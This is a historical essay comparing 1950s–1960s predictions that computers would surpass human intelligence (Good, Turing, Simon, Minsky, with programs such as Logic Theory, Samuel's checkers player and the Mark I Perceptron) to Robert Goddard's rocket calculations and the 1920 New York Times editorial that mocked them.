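# Early predictions that computers would become much smarter than people, and the comparison with Goddard's rockets

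## What was predicted, and what computers could do in 1960

In the late 1950s and the 1960s, several computer scientists and mathematicians predicted that machines would match human intelligence and then far exceed it. Their forecasts have been compared with those of Robert Goddard, the American physicist who worked out before 1920 how a rocket could reach the Moon, and whom newspapers mocked for it. Goddard was still launching small rockets in the 1930s, so if the comparison is good, neither ridicule nor the weakness of early computers was strong evidence against the forecasts.

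### Three claims in one forecast

A forecast of this kind can contain separate claims about whether such a machine is possible, when it will come, and what will follow, and each claim needs different evidence. Facts about brains and circuits bear on whether a machine could think as well as a person, while the date depends on money, the speed of engineering and the number of unsolved problems. What follows depends largely on the work people give the machines, above all whether they use them to design more machines. A forecaster can easily be right about one claim and badly wrong about another. For example, an engineer in 1920 could show that a rocket was able to reach the Moon and still not know whether the trip was ten years off or fifty.

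In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good made all three claims, with different degrees of confidence. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence would not stop at some modest level. He was least sure of the date, offering 1978 as a guess "for what it is worth", but wrote that an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow.

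These forecasts involve two kinds of machine. A human-level machine can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that an adult can do. An ultraintelligent machine, in Good's later term, far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. A program that beats everyone alive at one game is neither, and a machine with the abilities of a competent office worker would be human-level but far from ultraintelligent. Human-level machines might lead to ultraintelligent ones through what Good called an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth that follows once machines can design better machines than people can.

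### Turing, the Dartmouth proposal and Ashby

The idea came before the programs that made it look plausible. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published a paper on whether a computer could think. For the sake of argument, he defined thinking as being able to answer questions over a teleprinter as a person would. Good recalled that most scientists at the time denied that intelligent machines were feasible, and that speakers at computing conferences liked to repeat that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong.

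The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, reads Turing's 1950 paper as predicting that a machine able to think as well as a human would be possible by 2000. It would need storage for about a billion binary digits and the work of sixty programmers for fifty years. In a 1948 paper, not published until 1970, Turing had considered where to begin. He thought the sensors and motors of the day were probably too poor for a machine that moved about and saw things, so he favoured games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics. Much of the work of the 1950s did start with games and mathematics.

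John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in August 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They didn't say when this would happen. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that people could not write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Anyone who believed this could hope for quick progress without waiting for much bigger computers.

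W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist with a mathematical bent, described an "intelligence amplifier" in the 1956 volume *Automata Studies*. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared it to a bulldozer, whose engine multiplies the driver's muscle power. Ashby started from the idea that any random sequence, if it is long enough, contains all the answers. The difficulty is picking the right answer from the millions of candidates a machine can produce. Because an amplifier leaves a person at the controls, Ashby's claim is weaker than Turing's. Like the later forecasts, though, it includes the idea that a device could solve problems too complex for the human brain.

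### The IBM 704

A researcher with access to a large computer in the late 1950s might well have used an IBM 704. It weighed more than 30,000 pounds and cost $2 million, and it had 123 customers, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System*. IBM's manual, *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955), gives its speed as about 40,000 instructions a second on most problems.

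Its main memory consisted of small magnetic rings, each of which stored one binary digit in the direction of its magnetism. Thirty-six rings made up a "word", and customers could have between 4,096 and 32,768 words. The largest version held just under 1.2 million binary digits, or about 147 kilobytes, roughly one 850th of the storage Turing had named. A reel of magnetic tape held up to 900,000 words, but the machine read tape at 2,500 words a second, so a full reel took six minutes. A program that had to consult a large body of knowledge during a calculation would have spent most of its time waiting for the tape.

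### Rules of thumb and the Logic Theory program

With so little speed and memory, computers had to avoid most of the work. Suppose a driver without a map wants to reach a town to the north, ten junctions away, and every junction offers three roads. Trying every route could take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, separate drives. The rule "take the road that points most nearly north" cuts this to one drive, or a few if the driver sometimes has to turn back. But if the only bridge lies to the south, the rule will keep bringing the driver back to the same riverbank. Heuristic programming means programming a computer to search by rules of thumb like this one instead of trying every possibility, which is far faster but doesn't guarantee a solution.

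Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology applied the method to logic with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw. A proof is a chain of permitted steps from established statements to the theorem, and the number of possible chains multiplies with length, as the driver's routes do. Their first report, *The Logic Theory Machine* of June 1956, described a system that searched for proofs using rules of thumb like those researchers had seen people use to solve problems. The system was still a specification on paper, and Shaw later got it running on RAND's computer.

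They tested the program on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems (History of Information, *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*) and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. In a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) called that proof shorter and more "elegant" than the one in the book.

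This understandably impressed people. Proving theorems had seemed to require a trained mind, and a program had improved on the work of two famous logicians where its programmers did not expect it to. But these were the opening theorems of a very long book, the program failed on 14 of them, and Whitehead and Russell had already picked out the statements worth proving.

### Samuel's checkers program

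Arthur Samuel of IBM wanted a program that would get better with practice, and chose checkers because its rules are simple. But in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that searching the whole game would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices every billionth of a second.

So the program looked a few moves ahead and then estimated. It normally searched three moves deep, went further when a capture was pending, and stopped at twenty because it ran out of memory. Each position at the end of a line of play got a score, a weighted sum of the form

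score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ

where each t measures how far one side is ahead of the other on some feature, such as freedom to move or control of the centre, and each w is the weight of that feature. The program then worked backwards through the tree of moves. It assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine, and it chose the move that left it best off under that assumption. All this took about 30 seconds a move.

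Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In one, rote learning, the program stored the positions it met and their scores. Each score came from a search three moves deep, so when a new three-move search ended at a stored position, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It eventually stored about 53,000 positions on tape. It learned to play very good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game significantly would take at least twenty times as many positions. He rated the program a better-than-average novice, but "definitely not" an expert.

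Learning by generalization was the more ambitious method, because the program changed its own weights. After each move it compared the score it had first given a position with the score it got a move later by looking ahead. The later score was more reliable because it took account of how play might continue. If it was higher, the program gave more weight to the features that had favoured the machine, and if it was lower, less. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and regularly replaced the least useful one with another from the list.

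The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept the same ones throughout. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from what was presumably a bad set of weights.

Samuel's checkers program played extremely poorly in its first seven games and was still rather bad after fourteen. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during the next seven games found it "tricky but beatable". After 28 games it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", but it had not learned how to win a standard ending, two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel called the learning surprisingly fast but erratic, and a revised version proved much steadier.

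Samuel concluded from this, with "some certainty", that people could now devise learning schemes that would greatly outperform an average person. The program could learn to play better than Samuel in eight or ten hours of machine time, and by 1964, Burck reported, it beat him consistently. But Samuel had written the list of features himself, and knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent new ones. The method also had to be reprogrammed for every new task. Samuel contrasted it with networks of randomly connected switches, which he thought might one day become general-purpose learning machines, though practical ones were a long way off.

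### Rosenblatt's Perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, was building such a network. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented it as a model of how a brain stores information and uses it to recognise things. The laboratory then built a hardware version, the Mark I, and the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explained how to run it.

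The machine's camera had 400 light sensors behind its lens, arranged in a 20-by-20 square. Effectively random wiring led from the sensors to 512 association units. Each unit added up its incoming signals and switched on if the total passed a threshold. Each also had a dial, turned by a small electric motor, which set the positive or negative voltage that the unit sent on when it was active. The positions of these 512 dials were the machine's only memory. Eight response units summed the voltages, and each lit up if its sum was high enough.

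To train the machine, an operator showed it a pattern, looked at the response lights, and flipped a switch beside each wrong one. Current then flowed back to the motors of the association units that had contributed to the error, and the motors slowly turned the units' dials the other way. Every few seconds the operator checked whether the answer had changed, and stopped when it had. The machine went beyond Samuel's program in that nobody needed to tell it which features of a letter or a shape mattered.

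The perceptron's ability to recognise patterns was modest. Albert Murray of the same laboratory trained it to pick out the letter X, then tested it on X and nine other letters. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported that it identified every X but also gave the signal for X on 59% of the other letters, including every E and every O. It did better with simple shapes. Trained on a cross, it identified all 78 crosses and gave false alarms on 17% of the circles, squares, triangles and background patterns. In another run, presenting each pattern in four positions before the machine gave its result cut false alarms from 27% to 3%.

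The laboratory hoped to use machines of this family to search aerial photographs, but the Mark I could not take in an ordinary photograph. Its 400 sensors registered only black or white, which reduced a good picture to a jumble of spots. For the tests, Murray used tracings of ships and parked aircraft, filled in as solid silhouettes. Murray attributed the limitation to the input device and expected later machines to register finer detail. Even with better sensors, the network would still have been very small. Burck gave an estimate of about 10 billion neurons in the human brain, which is some twenty million for every association unit in the Mark I.

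## Goddard's rocket forecasts and their reception, 1919 to 1969

Goddard's rockets, like the Mark I Perceptron, were tiny compared with the machines their makers had in mind. He based his argument that a rocket could reach the Moon on a calculation and laboratory tests. He worked out the theory at Princeton University in 1912 and 1913, tested parts of it at Clark University in Worcester, Massachusetts, in 1915 and 1916, and sent the results to the Smithsonian Institution in December 1916. The Smithsonian gave him $5,000 to continue the work and later published the manuscript as *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (Goddard, 1919).

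The Moon takes up only a few pages of the paper. Goddard mainly wanted to send weather instruments above 20 miles, the limit for balloons, so he asked how heavy a rocket had to be at launch for one pound of it to reach a given height.

### The 1919 experiments

Ordinary rockets were too inefficient to reach extreme altitudes. Goddard fired two kinds from a heavy pendulum and measured how far the recoil swung it. Only about 2% of the powder's energy went into the motion of the exhaust, which left at roughly 1,000 feet a second. He then fired smokeless powder in a small steel chamber with a smooth, tapered nozzle like a steam turbine's. The gas left at up to 7,987 feet (2.43 kilometres) a second. In the most efficient test, 64% of the energy went into the jet, compared with about 40% for a diesel engine.

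A steel chamber strong enough to contain the burning powder weighs far more than a single charge. Goddard therefore proposed firing many cartridges in the same chamber, one after another, as a machine gun does, so that powder could make up most of the rocket's weight. For the greatest heights he added a second, smaller rocket, which would fire after the first had used up its powder and dropped away.

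Goddard calculated that with these improvements, a rocket weighing 12.33 pounds could lift one pound to 437 miles. With bundles of ordinary ship's rockets, lifting one pound to 232 miles would take rockets with a total mass more than six times that of the Earth.

### The rocket equation

The difference is so enormous because a rocket has to carry its own fuel. Early in the flight, most of what it pushes is fuel that it will burn later. Each extra kilometre a second therefore multiplies the launch weight. Without gravity or air,

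mass ratio = e^(v/c)

where v is the speed the rocket has to reach, c is the speed of its exhaust, and e is about 2.718. The mass ratio is the rocket's weight at launch divided by its weight when the fuel is spent.

To escape from the Earth, a rocket needs a speed (v) of about 11.2 kilometres a second. If its exhaust speed (c) is 2.4 kilometres a second, v/c is 4.67 and the mass ratio is about 106. For every 106 pounds at launch, one pound reaches space, including whatever is left of the engine. At an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second, which later engines achieved with liquid hydrogen and oxygen, v/c is 2.55 and the mass ratio falls to about 13.

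Goddard's highest recorded speed in air was slightly above 2.4 kilometres a second. In a vacuum, which matters more for this purpose, the highest speed he would rely on was 7,680 feet a second, or 2.34 kilometres a second.

| Exhaust speed (km/s) | Origin of the figure | Mass ratio needed for 11.2 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Ordinary ship's rocket | More than 10¹⁵ |
| 2.13 | Goddard's allowance for a complete rocket | About 190 |
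| 2.34 | Goddard's most reliable high result in a vacuum | About 120 |
| 2.4 | Round figure for the example | About 106 |
| 4.4 | Later hydrogen and oxygen engines | About 13 |

The formula leaves out gravity, air resistance and the weight of the casing and machinery that the rocket throws away as it climbs. Goddard first allowed for the casing and machinery, which add no thrust. He assumed they would make up one fifteenth of the discarded mass, which lowered the effective exhaust speed from an assumed 7,500 feet a second to 7,000, the 2.13 kilometres a second in the table.

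A rocket wastes fuel holding itself up if it climbs too slowly and pushing through dense air if it climbs too fast. Finding the ideal speed at every height was an unsolved mathematical problem, so Goddard divided the ascent into intervals. In each of the lower intervals, he tried several speeds and kept the one that needed the least mass. Higher up, where the air is so thin that the best speed became impractically large, he chose a moderate acceleration. He then multiplied the intervals' mass ratios together.

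Goddard calculated that a rocket would have to weigh 602 pounds at sea level to send one pound to an "infinite" altitude, from which it would never fall back. This is about three times the 190 pounds that the simple formula gives, and a rough check shows that gravity explains most of the difference. For most of the climb the rocket gained 150 feet per second every second while gravity took away up to 32, so the exhaust had to supply up to 182. If gravity kept its full strength throughout, this would raise the starting weight from 190 pounds to about 580. The check overstates the effect of gravity, which weakens with height, but it also leaves out air resistance and the slower start, which add to the weight needed.

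The starting mass required depended heavily on exhaust speed. Goddard calculated 438 pounds for a launch from 15,000 feet, but 351,000 pounds if the effective speed fell by half. In a note at the end of the paper, he calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen might reduce the 438 pounds to 43.5, "except for difficulties of application".

Goddard's weakest number was his allowance for machinery. Even after he subtracted all the unnecessary metal, his test chambers weighed about 120 times as much as a single charge. His figure required the powder to outweigh the chamber fourteen to one, so such a chamber would have to fire at least 1,680 times. The lightest chamber he built later weighed 22 times its charge and would still have needed more than 300 shots. When the First World War ended, he had a mechanism that flew straight and fired "a few cartridges".

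### A flash on the Moon

It would be hard to tell a rocket that had left Earth for good from one that had got lost. Goddard proposed hitting the dark face of the new Moon with flash powder that would ignite on impact, so that astronomers could see the flash.

To find out how much powder this would take, Goddard sealed small samples in glass tubes, pumped out most of the air, and set them off at night while observers watched from 2.24 miles away. They could see a flash from 0.0029 grams. The Moon, at 220,000 miles, is about 98,000 times as far away, and light weakens with the square of the distance, so a flash there would take nearly 10 billion times as much powder, or about 28 tonnes, to be visible to the naked eye. But a telescope one foot across collects about 23,000 times as much light as a pupil two millimetres wide, which reduces the amount to 2.67 pounds for a flash that is just visible.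 He wanted 13.82 pounds to make it "strikingly visible".

Goddard supposed the last part of the rocket would weigh four times as much as the powder. Each pound sent required 602 pounds at launch, so the whole rocket would weigh 3.2 tons for the faint flash and 16.6 tons for the bright one. He thought eight or ten tons would certainly be enough. He admitted that the plan was "not of obvious scientific importance".

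### The *New York Times* editorial

In January 1920 the Smithsonian announced Goddard's paper in a press release, and newspapers across the country focused their coverage on the Moon. The *Boston Herald* ran the story on its front page, with a headline saying the rocket "May Hit Face Of The Moon", according to Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor*.

The *New York Times* responded on 13 January with an unsigned editorial, *A Severe Strain on the Credulity*. Its writer accepted that the rocket was a "practicable" way to reach the top of the atmosphere, but doubted that it could travel on to the Moon. The writer argued that explosions could not speed the rocket up once it left the air, because it would have only a vacuum to react against, and said that Goddard seemed to lack the knowledge "ladled out daily in high schools". Carter recounts in *Rockets to the Moon* that the writer even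 suspected a deliberate mistake, of the kind that readers forgave in a Jules Verne novel.

People usually leave out the editorial's ending, which the blog We Love Garrett Reisman (2008) reproduces. In it, the writer concedes that the rocket "may reach the moon" if it leaves the atmosphere fast enough and its makers aim it correctly, but still doubts that it could carry enough powder to make a visible flash. This was a much better objection than the one about the vacuum, since Goddard needed a rocket of several tons and had never flown anything like it.

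Burning gas drives a rocket forward by pressing on the inside of the chamber as it escapes out the back. The physical mistake was to think that the exhaust pushes against the air. If a 100-kilogram rocket throws out one kilogram of gas at 2,400 metres a second, the remaining 99 kilograms gain about 24 metres a second in the other direction. This happens even in a vacuum, and air only slows the rocket down.

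Goddard had tested this about four years before the editorial, and the paper it attacked included the results. He hung a small steel chamber from a spring at the top of a tank about ten feet high and pumped out the air until the pressure was between 0.5 and 7.5 millimetres of mercury, at most a hundredth of normal air pressure. When he fired the chamber, a pointer recorded its recoil on smoked glass.

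Gas bouncing off the bottom of the tank could have pushed the chamber up and produced a false result. Goddard half filled the tank with wire fencing to break up the jet, and repeated the tests in a second tank, a loop of pipe in which friction slowed the gas. He also built a small meter to measure the rebound, which was much less than 1% of the recoil. Exhaust speeds were generally a little higher in the vacuum than in air, and 22% higher in one comparison.

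Carter describes a simpler demonstration, in which Goddard fired a revolver in a vacuum to show that it still recoiled. The tank had already provided far stronger evidence. Goddard also replied in *Scientific American* with *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921), which set out to refute "some popular fallacies" about the idea.

### The flight of 16 March 1926

In the 1919 paper, Goddard called smokeless powder "an ideal substance" and based all the main calculations on it. He mentioned hydrogen and oxygen only in the note at the end. *The origins of liquid-fueled rockets* (Launius and Coopersmith, 2025) says he argued in the paper that only liquid-fuel rockets could reach the upper atmosphere and orbit, but the paper doesn't support this. He had, however, written about liquid fuel as early as 1909, and he began trying to make it work in 1921, as Clark University's *March 16, 1926* explains.

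Liquid propellants removed the need to reload a heavy chamber hundreds of times, but the engine had to mix and burn two liquids smoothly, and something had to force them into the chamber under pressure. Goddard spent years on pumps. In a test on 6 December 1925, a rocket with pumps lifted its own weight, but he judged it too heavy to fly. He then removed the pumps and used the pressure of evaporating liquid oxygen to drive the fuel. He made this change after the December test, although many accounts credit it with that test's success. It made the rocket light enough to fly, but the arrangement had little future in large rockets.

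The rocket was about eleven feet tall and weighed ten pounds, according to NASA's *From Cabbages to Countdowns*, and it burned gasoline with liquid oxygen. Goddard put the motor at the top because he thought that would keep the rocket steady. He launched it on 16 March 1926 from a relative's farm in Auburn, Massachusetts, with his wife Esther, an assistant and a colleague watching. It roared but did not rise until it had burned enough fuel to lighten it. It then flew for 2.5 seconds, climbed 41 feet, and landed 184 feet away. Its average speed was about 60 miles an hour.

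Popular Science's centenary article, *The first modern rocket launched 100 years ago*, wrongly gives the rocket's flight time as 42 seconds and its height as 184 feet. The 184 feet was the horizontal distance it travelled.

Launius and Coopersmith compare the flight to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, because it demonstrated the core technology for reaching space.

### New Mexico in the 1930s

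In the summer of 1929, one of Goddard's rockets exploded about ninety feet above Auburn. Police and ambulances went looking for casualties, and a local newspaper ran a headline saying that a Moon rocket had missed its target, with the distance given to the nearest half mile. Public anger made it impossible for Goddard to continue there, so in 1930 he set up a test site in the desert near Roswell, New Mexico.

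The Guggenheim family paid for most of the work at Roswell. The Smithsonian contributed some money, and Clark, where Goddard was a professor, also supported him. Esther Goddard later remembered him as "an extremely happy man" in these years, with adequate funds. Launius and Coopersmith's *Esther Goddard* (2026) describes how she photographed the launches, deciphered his notes, kept the accounts, sewed the parachutes and put out the brush fires that the rockets started. In NASA's *Robert Goddard's Enigmatic Path toward Space* (2026), the historian James Anderson writes that the money came in uneven amounts and never allowed Goddard to expand much. Both accounts can be true, since Goddard wanted only a few people around him.

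Graham, writing for NASA's Earth Observatory, credits Goddard with the first gyroscopic control of a rocket in 1932, the first liquid-fuel rocket to fly faster than sound in 1935, and the first successful launch of a rocket with a swivelling motor under gyroscopic control in 1937. All three helped with keeping a rocket pointed the right way, a problem the 1919 calculation had barely touched.

None of Goddard's rockets rose above 9,000 feet, or about 2.7 kilometres, according to American Heritage. He had aimed to go higher than the 20 miles that balloons could reach, but after two decades he had reached less than a tenth of that height. His supersonic rocket of 1935 flew at roughly 700 miles an hour, about one thirty-sixth of the speed needed to escape from the Earth. Anyone who judged the prospects of space travel by Goddard's altitude record would have thought them very poor.

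Many people thought space travel was infeasible, though often for bad reasons. Carter collects several examples. In 1927 the astronomer William Pickering told a magazine that the only feasible way of getting to the Moon was through the eyepiece of a telescope. In 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion, the news agency Science Service reassured Americans that a rocket could not carry enough fuel to escape even from Mars. But escape from Mars takes only about 5 kilometres a second. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 2.4 kilometres a second can reach that with a mass ratio of 8, meaning that it weighs 8 times as much with its fuel as without it.

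Other doubts were reasonable. T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the science-fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*, thought a rocket's acceleration would crush its pilot, and nobody settled the question until the late 1950s. Goddard also had supporters. *Popular Mechanics* and *Scientific American* occasionally endorsed rocket research, and Sloane's predecessor, Hugo Gernsback, praised Goddard in 1927 for proving his critics wrong about whether rockets could work in a vacuum.

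### What Goddard kept to himself

After the publicity of 1920, Goddard wrote that he had been "as uncommunicative as possible" in interviews. When he showed the Roswell site to Harry Guggenheim and the aviator Charles Lindbergh in 1935, he kept reporters two hundred yards away. *Time* reported in 1936 that he hated to stir up "gaudy talks of moon flights".

In private, Goddard had considered travel far beyond the Moon. On 14 January 1918 he wrote notes about the last migration of the human race, which would be necessary when the Sun grew cold. He put them in a friend's safe, in an inner envelope with the instruction that only an optimist should read them. They stayed unpublished until 1972. Centauri Dreams' *Robert Goddard's Interstellar Migration* (2013) summarises them.

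Goddard thought that people could travel to other stars inside an asteroid or a small moon if they learned to control atomic energy. The trip would take thousands of years, and the passengers' descendants might change in character along the way. Without atomic energy, the travellers might have to spend the journey in a kind of suspended animation, waking every 10,000 years on the way to the nearest stars and every million years on longer trips. If this failed too, people could send out living matter from which human beings might evolve. Each expedition would carry humanity's knowledge, art and tools in condensed form, so that a new civilisation could start where the old one ended.

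Goddard locked these notes away two years before the *Times* editorial appeared, so he was already guarding some of his ideas before the event that, in the usual story, turned an open man into a recluse. Anderson attributes the secrecy mainly to shyness and a fear that others would take his ideas, and thinks that the mockery made it worse. Because of his secrecy, Goddard missed exchanges with other engineers that might have sped up his work.

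Goddard doesn't seem to have given a date for any of his forecasts. The 1919 paper names no year for a Moon shot and estimates only how long the trip would last, a day or two if the rocket left a little faster than necessary. Anderson doesn't mention a date, and neither do Launius and Coopersmith in their account of the paper. Goddard may have given one in a letter or an interview, but the published forecast was about what was physically possible.

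However, Goddard gave the impression that the work was nearly done. His paper ends by claiming that only "certain necessary preliminary experiments" remained before someone could build a rocket to carry instruments to any height. He was badly wrong about this. He could use his calculation to work out how much powder he needed, but it was almost no help in estimating how many years it would take to make the pumps, valves and steering work.

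### The V-2, Apollo 11 and the correction

The German army developed the first rockets to reach great heights. In 1929 Willy Ley, an officer of the German rocket society, asked the rocket theorist Hermann Oberth whether anyone would need rockets to carry mail 500 kilometres. Oberth replied that rockets would be needed to carry a thousand pounds of dynamite that far. Three years later the army recruited the society's most promising young member, Wernher von Braun, and it later built a research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast.

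Carter quotes the British writer Arthur C. Clarke, who put the cost of Goddard's initial work at about $11,000 and that of Peenemünde at £35 million. In October 1942 Peenemünde's V-2 rocket, which burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, climbed above 80 kilometres, about thirty times as high as anything Goddard had launched. The V-2 relied on physics already known in 1919, but Germany had put a large organisation and a great deal of money behind it.

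Goddard spent the war working on rockets for the US Navy. In 1945, a few months before he died, he examined a captured V-2 that closely resembled his own designs. Engineers who face the same problems often arrive at similar solutions, so the resemblance does not show that the Germans copied him. American missiles used his designs. Esther Goddard, who secured 131 of his 214 patents, complained to the US Army in 1957, and an engineer there found that the Army had infringed the patents. NASA settled the case in 1960 for $1 million. The agency had already named its new space centre outside Washington after him.

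The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in September 1959, as Goddard had proposed in his paper forty years earlier. Apollo 11 went well beyond his proposal by taking people there and bringing them back. It launched on 16 July 1969 with a crew that included Buzz Aldrin, whose father had been a student of Goddard's, as Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* notes.

The next day, while the astronauts were on their way, the *Times* printed a correction, which Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) reproduces. The editors quoted the old editorial, said it was "now definitely established" that a rocket can work in a vacuum, and wrote that the *Times* regretted the error. Astronautics Now objects that this wording implies scientists settled the matter only after 1920. By 1920, Newton's laws had implied for more than two centuries that rockets could work in a vacuum,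 and Goddard had confirmed it with measurements in a tank in Worcester.

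## The forecasts of Simon, Newell and Minsky, 1957 to 1967

Goddard seems never to have given a date for his Moon rocket, but Herbert Simon, one of the three creators of the Logic Theory program, set a ten-year deadline for four of his predictions about computers. He announced them on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was joint work with Allen Newell, and the journal *Operations Research* published it early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

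### The Pittsburgh talk

The guests at the banquet worked in operations research, which uses mathematics to help run organisations, for example by scheduling production. Simon told them that their methods suited only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known procedure that doesn't take too long. He said that most of what executives decide is ill-structured. A sick-leave policy, for example, is made of words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Operations research had therefore helped production clerks more than boards of directors, he argued. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces much of his argument.

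Simon thought heuristic programming was about to change this. He said that intuition, insight and learning were no longer "exclusive possessions of humans", because people could program any large, fast computer to show them. He admitted that these were very strong assertions and that there were still very few successful programs. Besides the Logic Theory program, he mentioned one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played fair checkers, and several that knew the rudiments of chess. Another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and "a competent judge" had told Simon it was aesthetically interesting.

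He then predicted that within ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

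A computer could have fulfilled any of the first three predictions by doing one thing very well, without being anything like a human-level machine. The fourth was about what psychologists would do.

Simon made a much broader claim in summing up the 1957 talk. He said there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He then predicted that their abilities would grow rapidly until "in a visible future" they could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is the closest the talk came to predicting a human-level machine, and Simon gave no date for it. The prediction is also about range more than quality, since a computer that handled every kind of problem badly would still fit the wording.

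Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project. He finds it unclear what Simon meant, but thinks that the sentence, read beside the ten-year predictions, sounds as if Simon expected very general systems within a few decades. That reading seems fair, as long as we don't apply the ten-year deadline to the broad claim.

In October 1964, three years before the deadline, Burck reported that Simon still stood by the predictions, although no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. Simon and Newell also expected that a program would one day do practically everything a human brain can do. Simon even looked forward to computers that solved problems too ill-structured for people, which would mean that computers surpassed people in at least some kinds of work. Burck gave no dates for these expectations.

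### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". He made it in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which he reprinted in a book in 1965. He wrote the essay, about the company of 1985, for a volume celebrating the tenth anniversary of the business school at Carnegie (Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*).

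*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes this sentence by itself as an example of overconfidence. In Simon's essay, the sentence begins with "technologically" and contrasts with the next one, which begins with "economically". Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require "flexible manipulation" of relatively rough surroundings. His examples were some manual work, operating machines such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. He thought people would do less of a company's daily work and more maintenance of the system that did it.

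Whoever gives up least by doing a job has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either prepare 100 invoices or dig two metres of trench, while a person can prepare five invoices or dig one metre. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 50 invoices for each metre it digs, while the person gives up only five. If a company moves the machine from digging to invoices for an hour, and has a person dig for two hours instead of preparing invoices, it gets the same length of trench and 90 more invoices. As long as machine time is scarce, the company gets more done by leaving the digging to people.

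Simon predicted that people would still have jobs in 1980 even though machines would be able to do them. Contrary to a common impression, he did not expect machines to replace everyone within twenty years. His prediction about jobs doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do, because comparative advantage still applies when machines are better at everything.

This passage makes Muehlhauser doubt that Simon was talking about a human-level machine. A stronger reason for doubt is that Simon wrote of "machines" in the plural. Many specialized machines could together do any work a person can do, even if none of them had the general ability of an adult. Simon knew how valuable that ability was. Langlois quotes another passage from the essay, in which Simon listed the advantages people still had over machines. The first was the use of the brain as "a flexible general-purpose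 problem-solving device".

Simon's economic forecasts also suggest that he did not expect machines to transform the world by improving themselves. In May 1966 he defended the 1965 book in a letter to The New York Review of Books, after the economist Robert Heilbroner had criticised it. The letter gives his predicted average incomes as $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and mentions $112,000 for 2046. These figures double every twenty years, or grow by about 3.5% a year. Such steady growth would be an odd prediction from someone who expected machines to take over scientific research. Simon also called automation a "bogeyman" and thought that the economic problems of his own generation and the next would come from scarcity.

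### Minsky on machines that surpass people

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, was more willing to talk about machines beyond the human level. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. This is a bigger claim than any of Simon's dated ones, because it is about machines surpassing human general intelligence. But Minsky said only that they "may", and he was 33, so "our lifetime" could easily have run into the next century, as his own did until his death in 2016.

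Minsky was more careful in print that January, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that people were on the threshold of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate, but in the next sentence he said his purpose was not to guess about the future. He was also modest about existing programs, writing that a visitor to Earth who went looking for the mechanical brains they had heard about would find a few machines proving "rather undistinguished" theorems, occasionally beating their designers at games, or telling hand-printed letters apart. Minsky thought this was still enough to justify both interest and concern.

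Minsky was bolder in a panel discussion the same year. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had two or three years earlier. The computer was the same, so the improvement must have come from the programs. Minsky doubted that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", but he thought it possible. He was more willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too.

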